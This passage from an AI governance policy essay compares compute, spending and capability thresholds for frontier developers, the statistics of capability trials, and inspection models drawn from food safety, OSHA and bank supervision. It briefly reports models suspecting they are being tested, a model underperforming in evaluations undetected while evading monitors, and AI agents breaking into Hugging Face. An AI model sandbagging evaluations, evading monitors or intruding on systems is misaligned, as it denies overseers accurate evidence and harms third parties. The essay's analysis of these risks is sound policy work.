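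The restriction assures smaller companies that an official can't extend the rules to them, and it leaves Congress in control of how far the regime reaches. But Congress could provide most of that assurance by allowing reductions down to a fixed floor, say 10^25, or by requiring a long notice period.

### Two hypothetical labs

Suppose a lab has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months, it has spent $1.2 billion on AI development and earned $40 million in revenue. The model used three times the American compute threshold, so the lab is a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. The lab isn't in the large tier, because the bill requires developers to meet both a spending test and a revenue test. It meets the first, but its revenue is $10 million below the minimum.

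The lab would still have to report critical safety incidents, and publish a report on the model if it released it. It would not have to write a safety framework, register or hire an auditor. If it kept the model for internal use, it would not have to publish the report, but the bill's emergency power to stop a model would still apply. The state laws would also put the lab in their lower tier, because its revenue is far below $500 million. In Europe, the lab would have the full systemic-risk duties as soon as it put the model on the market, whatever its revenue.

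The revenue test does not seem to protect anyone who needs it. A start-up with little money is already exempt because it spends too little to meet the spending test. The revenue test adds an exemption only for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and sold very little, and a company that can spend that much can afford an auditor.

The bill also loses the main advantage of using several indicators. A bank has to shrink many parts of its business to lower its Basel score much, but a developer leaves the large tier by falling below either the revenue or the spending threshold. A lab with $55 million in revenue could postpone a $6 million contract and avoid the annual audit. If exceeding either threshold were enough to put a developer in the large tier, the lab would also have to cut its spending below $1 billion. The simplest fix would be to drop the revenue test from the large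 tier.

Suppose a second company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. This is five times the European threshold and half the American one, so only the European rule applies, even if the company earns $20 billion a year. The company then improves the same model with another 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all count this later training, so the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model crosses the American threshold without the company starting a new model.

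### Whether to sort companies or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base regulation on the company rather than the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

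Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. Once a drug has left the factory, little that the manufacturer does will make it more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so regulators supervise the institution. Similarly, a foreign government might steal an AI developer's poorly guarded algorithm and use it to build its own powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together as one system, with each model far below the compute threshold. Rules that apply only to individual large models would miss all of these risks.

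Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, which is the problem behind the device supplements. Under the entity-based approach, the developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities in whatever it was training, storing or using, whether it called the result a new model or an update. It would also report major decisions between those regular reports.

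One objection is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already count affiliates toward their financial thresholds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise a more worrying objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer for regulating those developers. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point using the Chinese company DeepSeek, and advise against generic thresholds based on the size of the developer. A small company can build a very influential model, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The point about small companies counts against both Ball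 and Ramakrishnan's proposal and the revenue and headcount tests. The point about large companies counts more against the revenue and headcount tests, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue is unlikely to spend $1 billion developing AI.

The American laws combine regulation by model with regulation by company. They use a model to identify which companies are covered, then impose some duties on the whole company, such as internal governance and protecting model weights from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. Its weakness is that a company with no single model above 10^26 operations is exempt, however much it spends. A better rule would cover any developer that had trained one such model *or* spent more than $1 billion a year. That might include a few companies whose models are all fairly low-risk, but the cost to them would be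 small compared with their research budgets.

Neither trigger would cover a cheap and dangerous model from a small company. To cover such a model, the regulator needs something like the European Commission's power to designate a model based on its capabilities.

### Whether training compute still tracks danger

Training compute was a reasonable proxy for danger when developers made most of their progress through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. More compute produced more capable models fairly predictably. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99% of a model's training compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

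OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, relied much more on reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers thought training after pretraining took 10 to 20% of the total. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between o1 and its successor o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

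This change doesn't defeat the thresholds by itself, since the American laws count all of a model's training, but it makes training compute harder to count. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, shows how a developer calculates this under the EU's guidelines. The formula multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The developer also had to count a separate block of 32 chips that ran a model to grade answers during reinforcement learning.

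Small differences in these inputs can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a company trains a model for 250 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the total is about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, and the American laws don't apply. If they average 50%, the total rises to about 1.1 × 10^26, which is enough for the laws to apply.

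Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from the middle, or let a model keep learning while customers use it. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but states could settle them differently, and companies would have an incentive to choose the most convenient answer. An outsider may be unable to check the figure without monitoring the data centre. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide whether it covered them, and that widespread "null compliance" followed. When a company published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was breaking the law or had decided that the law didn't apply to it.

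Inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it, is a more basic problem. Many models perform better on hard tasks when they have more of it, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold counts training compute and none counts inference. The paper also lists four ways to build a model with frontier abilities that stays below the thresholds: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute on inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* notes that EU regulators would have to stretch the Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" quite far to cover abilities that come from inference.

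Adding inference to the total wouldn't help much, because total inference mostly measures popularity. A chatbot that answers billions of simple questions uses far more inference than a small team using a model to search for weaknesses in a power grid. Compute per task would be more informative, but it changes with every request and depends on the customer as well as the developer.

The compute thresholds therefore miss some dangerous models and, as computing gets cheaper, will cover more and more harmless ones. But unlike other measures, compute can be estimated before training begins. Test results require a trained model, and evidence of real-world impact comes only after release. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that, if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look, and *Beyond Training* takes much the same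 view.

If compute is only a filter, a false alarm does little harm, because the developer of a harmless model can show through testing that it doesn't need the heavier duties. That is an argument for setting the threshold low, closer to Europe's 10^25 than to America's 10^26, and limiting the first duties to telling the regulator about the model, estimating its compute and testing it for dangerous abilities.

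## Using capability thresholds to trigger closer oversight

A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models to test. The test results should then determine how closely it supervises the developer, which requires capability thresholds. Developers wrote the capability thresholds in use today to guide their own decisions. A law that relies on them turns a company's internal test into a legal trigger, and the tests aren't yet reliable enough to be used that way on their own.

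### What the companies' thresholds measure

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* when it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that a new version was coming.

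For some of its thresholds, Google DeepMind requires both safeguards and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| | Threshold | Ability that crosses it | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Filters on dangerous requests, vetted access, constant testing of the safeguards, protection against theft |
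| | New types of chemical or biological weapon | Standing in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Equally strong protection across more uses, and warnings to policymakers |
| | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough access and autonomy for disastrous sabotage to be plausible | Published reports on the model's behaviour and how Anthropic monitors it |
| | Automated research | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Much stronger security, full logs of AI development, outside review |
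| OpenAI | High (biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement) | Amplifying existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release |
| | Critical (same fields) | Opening new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked levels (weapons, stealth) | Material risk of significant harm, or enough stealth to threaten human control | Risk assessments and proportionate safeguards |
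| | Critical levels for misuse (weapons, cyber, manipulation) | Adding to expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before public release, and better protection of the weights |
| | Critical levels for AI research | Substantially speeding up AI progress, or automating any Google team that works on it | The same for risky internal uses, with stronger security |

The thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber describes what a model can do, such as find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold depends on how much harm the model would add. Applying it requires estimating how many people would try to build a weapon and how far they would get without AI. Two careful companies could test the same model, get the same scores and still disagree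 about whether it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though the company's legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists them among four catastrophic risks and cites Anthropic's own Mythos model as evidence.

### What the companies loosened and tightened in 2026

Anthropic made the largest change, in February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the latter unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as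 when it has a clear lead.

Anthropic is probably right about the competitive problem, which is a good reason to have a law. But a regulator can no longer assume that Anthropic will hold a model at a threshold until the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic became stricter in other respects. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to demand an outside review of these reports.

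Google DeepMind added a higher security standard and the tracked levels, which catch smaller dangers earlier. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both additions but calls the new governance section thin, and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

OpenAI tightened its practice before it revised its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version did not specify how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI therefore had to work out much of its response in August 2026, when it already had such a model.

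### The EU code's risk tiers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks for similar thresholds, which it calls tiers. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. For each of the main systemic risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model, so the developer always has to decide in advance what would count as a higher level of risk. The developer must also plan safeguards for each tier, include a safety margin, and justify how much risk it considers acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, it can't carry on as before.

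The code makes tiers compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Some companies' lists are shorter. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and into the company's other policies. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, but this isn't necessarily a breach of the code, because Anthropic covers legal duties that go beyond that policy in separate documents.

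The code lets each developer decide where to set its tiers. Two signatories can set very different biology tiers and both comply, as long as each can defend its choice to the AI Office.

### From a test result to a legal duty

Suppose a law moved a model into a higher tier once it raised a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon by 20 percentage points, compared with using the internet alone. The number is invented, but a legal threshold needs to be about this precise for two testers to agree on whether a model has crossed it.

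The developer would first have to get the best performance it could out of the model, a process researchers call capability elicitation. This would mean using a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, connecting it to suitable software, and letting skilled people work with it. If the developer does this badly, a dangerous model looks safe. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies by the evaluation group METR, found that only seven included a commitment to elicitation.

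To make the comparison, the developer recruits 80 science graduates and gives them a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills. Half of them have only the internet, and the other half also have the model. Four of the 40 people without the model succeed (10%), compared with ten of the 40 with it (25%). The model seems to add 15 percentage points, which is under the threshold. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +31 points, so the model could be useless to a would-be attacker or well above the threshold.

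A safety margin is meant to cover this uncertainty, as well as any improvement in the model after the test. The law could require the whole interval to lie below 20 points, in which case this model would count as having crossed the threshold. A clearly harmless model would easily pass the same trial. If four people in each group had succeeded, the interval would have ended at about 13 points. Borderline models would need much larger trials. To clear a model that really did add 15 points, the developer would need around 430 people in each group.

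Developers have struggled to set a margin in advance. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought evaluation science was too immature to support a precise one. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds designed to go off before a model can reach a critical level between full assessments. If the company then judges that the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold.

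Under the companies' frameworks, the developer also declares whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, make the final decision about a risk assessment. At OpenAI, management decides after an internal group advises it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A law could leave the first declaration to the developer, require the developer to send the regulator the underlying results, and let the regulator declare a crossing if the developer doesn't.

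The duties and deadlines follow from the declaration. In the biology case, they might be:

- The developer tells the regulator within three days of seeing the result.
- An outside team repeats the test within 30 days, with more participants.
- The developer strengthens its security before it releases the model or gives more of its staff access.
- The deadline for reporting safety incidents falls from 15 days to three, because a thief or a careless user could now do much more harm in two weeks.

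The extra duties are not a penalty, so the developer stays at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid unless it misses a deadline or hides a result. The duties lapse if the whole interval from the outside team's larger trial falls below 20 points.

### How a capital ratio differs

Bank supervisors already have a numerical trigger of this sort. A bank's capital ratio is the money it has available to absorb losses, divided by its assets after weighting them for risk. A bank with $6 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 6%. If it loses $2 billion, the ratio falls to about 4%, which is below the international minimum of 4.5%. The supervisor then intervenes, automatically in some countries. Two accountants who apply the same rules should calculate nearly the same ratio and can see how close the bank is to the minimum.

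Capability tests are much more sensitive to the tester's effort. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with 50 attempts it is about 92%. An attacker who can check automatically whether an attack has worked will be willing to pay for 50 attempts, so a regulator has to specify the number of attempts as well as the score.

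Tests also become less informative over time, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. It also had experts test Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence. A legislator in 2025 could hardly have written the right score into a statute, because the most informative tests didn't exist yet.

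The results may also arrive late. Banks report their ratios every quarter, whether or not they are launching anything. Google DeepMind tests models at various points in development but commits to a full assessment only before a model's first external release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a trigger tied to release would have missed it. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research even later, only after the company has used it to speed up progress.

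Another difference from bank supervision is that an AI model may suspect it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, and a model that suspects a test may behave unusually well. Capability tests are less vulnerable to this because a model can't fake an attack that works, so a high score is still good evidence of danger.

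A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model might have held back. The institute's finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 held back, and suspecting a test is very different from deliberately failing it. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade their monitors. A regulator should therefore give more weight to a test that finds a dangerous ability than to one that doesn't.

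Capital ratios are a much better legal trigger than anything available for AI, but they have problems too. Large banks calculate some of their own risk weights, and Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements at the end of 2022, a few months before it collapsed.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist suggests a measure that would be closer to a ratio (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare their models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a sample text, the tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over the sample, and a lower figure means better prediction.

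*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan, under which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not exceed them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though nobody can yet say what those abilities will be.

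Perplexity is continuous, and a developer can measure it before deploying the model. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes Anthropic's figures look better. If two models predict a page equally well, with a total −log *p* of 900, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens averages 0.90 per token and the one that splits it into 1,500 averages 0.60. The labs could solve this by using the same page and dividing by the number of characters instead.

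Regulators would find it harder to account for later training. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, general ability at a given perplexity rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish a model that is good at biology from one that is good at poetry. It may well be a better first filter than compute, since it reflects improvements in efficiency, but regulators would still have to test for dangerous abilities.

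### Weak tests, moving thresholds and three remedies

A developer that finds a dangerous ability has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay a product, so it has an incentive not to find one. This can affect the results even if nobody lies, because the developer can stop testing a little early or give the testers less computing power than a determined attacker would use.

A developer can also employ fewer testers. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, an outsider who sees a reassuring test result has little idea how thoroughly anyone tested the model.

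Developers can also redraw the thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. The July change concerned a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose AI capabilities normally improve ninefold a year on Anthropic's measure, and one year they would have improved only threefold without AI tools, but the tools kept the gain at ninefold. A ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains, so the tools doubled the year's progress. Under the July wording this isn't "dramatic acceleration", because the overall pace stayed the same.

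Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is poor evidence of that. The definition is reasonable, and Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which is more than most countries' laws require. It is still uncomfortable that a company with a model near the threshold decides where the threshold is.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also both allow for rivals' models when they assess risk. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on such a comparison. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Bank regulation doesn't allow a bank to run down its capital just because a competitor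 has.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for caution about the obvious remedy of having the regulator set the thresholds. It argues that regulators know less than developers and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. It recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, then adding specific rules over time. For thresholds, this suggests that the regulator should define the dangerous ability and the harm, and the developer should propose tests that the regulator can reject.

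The regulator would need the power to change the metric as well as the number, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend for thresholds generally. To prevent convenient revisions, any relaxation should apply only to models that the developer hasn't yet tested. The companies might not resist all of this. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are good enough, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called on 30 November for shared safety standards.

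Another remedy is default crossing, where a model counts as having crossed the threshold whenever tests can't rule it out. OpenAI did this voluntarily with Astra. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber ability and would act accordingly. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring, and promised to bring in government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Eleven days later, many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

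OpenAI started the precaution 25 days before it was sure, and the precaution turned out to be justified. This is only one case, and OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face break-in, which must have made it more cautious than usual. But it shows that a developer can act on an unclear result without abandoning the product.

Default crossing also gives developers a reason to pay for better trials, because a small, sloppy trial produces a wide confidence interval, which brings extra duties under this rule. No test can rule out danger completely, so the rule needs a standard that developers can realistically meet. Otherwise every model would cross by default, and the regulator would learn nothing from a model's place in the upper tier. In the biology example, developers meet the standard by getting the whole interval below 20 points.

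If the developer gives the model poor tools, even a trial with 1,000 people could produce a precise but wrong result, such as a narrow confidence interval around zero. Catching this error requires outside evaluators who have access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse and enough time to try their own methods. The EU code already expects outside evaluators in most cases, with exceptions such as when a developer can't find a qualified one. Anthropic's proposal for legislation would have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports.

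The regulator should also decide what happens if the outside evaluators disagree with the company. With Astra, OpenAI decided both that the model was dangerous and that its safeguards were good enough for release. A law could let the developer decide alone that a model is dangerous, because a company is unlikely to declare this falsely, but require an outside evaluator to finish testing before the developer decides that the safeguards are good enough.

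## Deciding how closely to inspect each tier

A developer's tier determines its duties, but the regulator still has to check that it carries them out. It must decide how often to inspect, whether to choose targets at random or by risk score, and whether inspectors should visit a company or work there permanently. Food and workplace inspectors visit, while the Federal Reserve assigns dedicated teams to the largest American banks year-round. Researchers have run experiments on some of these choices, so the evidence is better here than for enforcement pyramids as a whole.

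### Food hygiene: a score that sets the next visit

English councils inspect food businesses under the Food Standards Agency's *Food Law Code of Practice (England)*. The officer first gives points for hazard based on the type of food, how the business processes it, how many people eat it, and whether they include the very young, the old or the sick. The officer then adds points for poor hygiene, a building in bad condition, and managers who inspire little confidence. The total determines how soon an officer must return.

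| Category | Score | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 or more | Every 6 months |
| B | 72 to 91 | Every 12 months |
| C | 52 to 71 | Every 18 months |
| D | 31 to 51 | Every 24 months |
| E | 30 or less | Every 36 months |

A high-street restaurant gets 30 points for handling high-risk food and 5 for serving mostly local people. If it is well run, it might get 5 more each for hygiene, building and management, for a total of 50, which puts it in category D. If a new owner lets standards fall and the officer gives 15, 15 and 20 instead, the total rises to 85 and the restaurant gets a visit every year.

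A factory that makes chilled ready meals and sells them nationwide starts with 75 points before an officer inspects it, which puts it in category B even if it is spotless.

The scheme adds hazard to conduct only to plan visits. An AI regulator should copy its rule that hazard alone sets the minimum frequency of visits, so the factory still gets its annual inspection however well it behaves.

The code varies the kind of check as well as the timing. Officers must inspect or audit businesses in categories A and B, but for most category E businesses they can work remotely and use a lighter check every other time.

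The scheme's weakness is staffing. Barnhouse (2026), in *Local authority performance update*, counts 1,582 full-time-equivalent hygiene officers for 590,000 food businesses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, or one for about every 370. In April 2026, councils had missed 1.8% of the inspections due in category A and 50.1% of those due in category E. If councils have to miss some inspections, they should miss those of the businesses that can do least harm, so the risk score is working as intended.

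The share of businesses rated at least "generally satisfactory" has stayed at 97% for five years, so the missed visits may not have mattered much. But the ratings come from inspections and can't reflect what has happened at businesses that nobody has visited. Another 36,000 businesses have no rating, and Barnhouse describes them as a significant unknown risk to public health. The AI equivalent would be a company that has crossed the compute threshold without telling anyone.

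Councils also report that they increasingly take officers off routine inspections to deal with other problems, in a year when formal enforcement actions reached their highest level in more than a decade. An AI regulator would face the same pressure on a larger scale. One major investigation could occupy most of a small office for months, so the regulator would need some examiners whom managers can't move off routine inspections.

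### What extra inspections achieve

The cleanest evidence that inspections work comes from California, where the state's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The study found no evidence that they reduced jobs or sales, or put firms out of business.

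The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval for injuries that starts at about 2%. But the lottery removes the bias that comes from inspecting the worst firms.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each random inspection by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

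Results were less encouraging in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The extra visits were allocated at random, and the plants that received them complied only slightly better.

The likely reason is that the regulator already knew roughly which plants to inspect. When it chose for itself, it visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues built a model of the regulator's choices and estimated that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

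The findings from California and Gujarat don't contradict each other. California's lottery picked from workplaces in dangerous industries, as Levine (2012) told Congress, and the study compared a visit with no visit. In Gujarat, the extra visits were added to a programme that already concentrated on the worst plants. A first visit to a dangerous site is worth a lot, much more than another visit to a fairly clean one. A legislature that judges its AI regulator by the number of inspections would encourage these less useful repeat visits.

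Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution. Targeting depends on accurate data, which often come from the firms themselves. In *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, the Center for Progressive Reform describes how OSHA, by choosing workplaces by their injury rate, inspected many firms that complied fully and missed others whose rates were low because they reported inaccurately.

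If an AI regulator sent extra inspectors to whichever developer reported the most incidents, it would spend its time at the most honest company, and the others would learn to report less.

Publishing inspection results might make each inspection more effective, since customers can then avoid badly run businesses. Los Angeles introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in 1998, and Jin and Leslie found in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. The finding became a favourite example of how disclosure can achieve the aims of regulation.

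Jin and Leslie's finding may well be wrong. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) expanded the hospital data, added records of illnesses that doctors have to report, and found that the result did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. Jin and Leslie defended their finding. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, using the full title to question whether grades in Los Angeles had reduced illness across all of Southern California.

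Public grades would probably do even less for AI. Diners can protect themselves from food poisoning by picking a clean restaurant, but picking a carefully supervised chatbot gives someone very little extra protection from a cyberattack that a stranger carries out with a different chatbot.

### Permanent supervision of large banks

American bank examiners used to visit a bank about once a year and review the quality of its loans as of that date. In the early 1990s, supervisors began to move toward continuous, forward-looking oversight because financial innovation was too fast for annual reviews to keep up. Today they spend much of their time at large banks examining how the bank manages and models risk and who is in charge of it. When they find a problem, they usually record a confidential supervisory finding with a timetable for fixing it, which they may or may not enforce.

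*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses differences between Federal Reserve districts to test whether closer attention helps. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank of a given size can therefore be the most important in its district or one of many, depending on where it has its headquarters.

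The top five or so banks in each district got more than twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The closely supervised banks had 15 to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, were no less profitable and grew about as fast.

Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020) adds that the earnings of closely supervised banks varied only 60% as much as those of their peers. Most of the benefit appeared in the recessions of the early 1990s, 2001 and 2008.

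Hirtle and colleagues can't rule out that leading banks in a district differ in some other way, such as facing weaker competition, or tell which of the examiners' activities helped. The comparison also excludes the very largest banks, because no lower-ranked bank is big enough to match them. So the study supports spending more hours on important firms, but it can't show that the most intensive supervision, with examiners permanently inside a giant bank, is worth its cost.

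If supervision mostly helps in bad years, an AI regulator could look like a waste of money for quite a while. A legislature that reviewed the regulator after two quiet years might well cut its staff shortly before they were needed.

### A risk score that failed in English hospitals

The Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and other care providers in England. It used a statistical tool to turn routine data about each hospital trust into a risk score, so that it could send inspectors first to the trusts most likely to be giving poor care. Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that these scores did not predict the ratings that large teams of expert inspectors later gave the same trusts.

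The data may have measured the wrong things, or the inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable. Either explanation should worry an AI regulator, which would have fewer indicators and less experienced inspectors.

The OSHA software's task was easier because injuries are common and countable, and there are enormous numbers of workplaces to learn from. "Good care" and "adequate safety testing" are much harder to measure.

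Penny Dash's 2024 review of the Commission found more basic failures. It was carrying out far fewer inspections than before the pandemic and had lost specialist expertise in a reorganisation. Some of its ratings combined results from inspections in different years, so a patient could be relying partly on old findings. The problem would be worse with AI, because an inspection from two years earlier would mostly cover models the company no longer sold.

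### Why frontier developers suit continuous supervision

A food inspector with 370 businesses has to choose which ones not to inspect this year, but an AI regulator with ten frontier developers can watch all of them. The developers' speed is a good reason to do so. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after it first warned about the model's cyber abilities. The food scheme's most frequent visits, every six months, could easily have missed the whole episode.

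The small number of companies also makes a statistical risk score nearly useless for choosing among them. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* recommends such scores to agencies that can inspect only a tiny proportion of their sites, a constraint the AI regulator doesn't face. The regulator also couldn't find out whether its score worked. Suppose it flags three of its ten developers as high-risk every year, and exactly one of the ten has a serious incident each year. A worthless score would flag that developer 30% of the time by luck. The score would have to be right three years in a row before luck became an implausible explanation (0.3³ is about 3%), and by then every company would have changed its models, its staff and probably its safety framework.

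The EU uses a much simpler signal, which is whether a company has signed its code of practice. According to Lawfare, the European Commission promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, and to send more numerous and detailed information requests to companies that haven't signed, of which Meta is the most prominent. This is a sensible way to encourage signatures but a weak guide to danger, because OpenAI had signed the code and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. The Commission can reasonably ask Meta for more paperwork, but it shouldn't send fewer examiners to OpenAI just because OpenAI signed.

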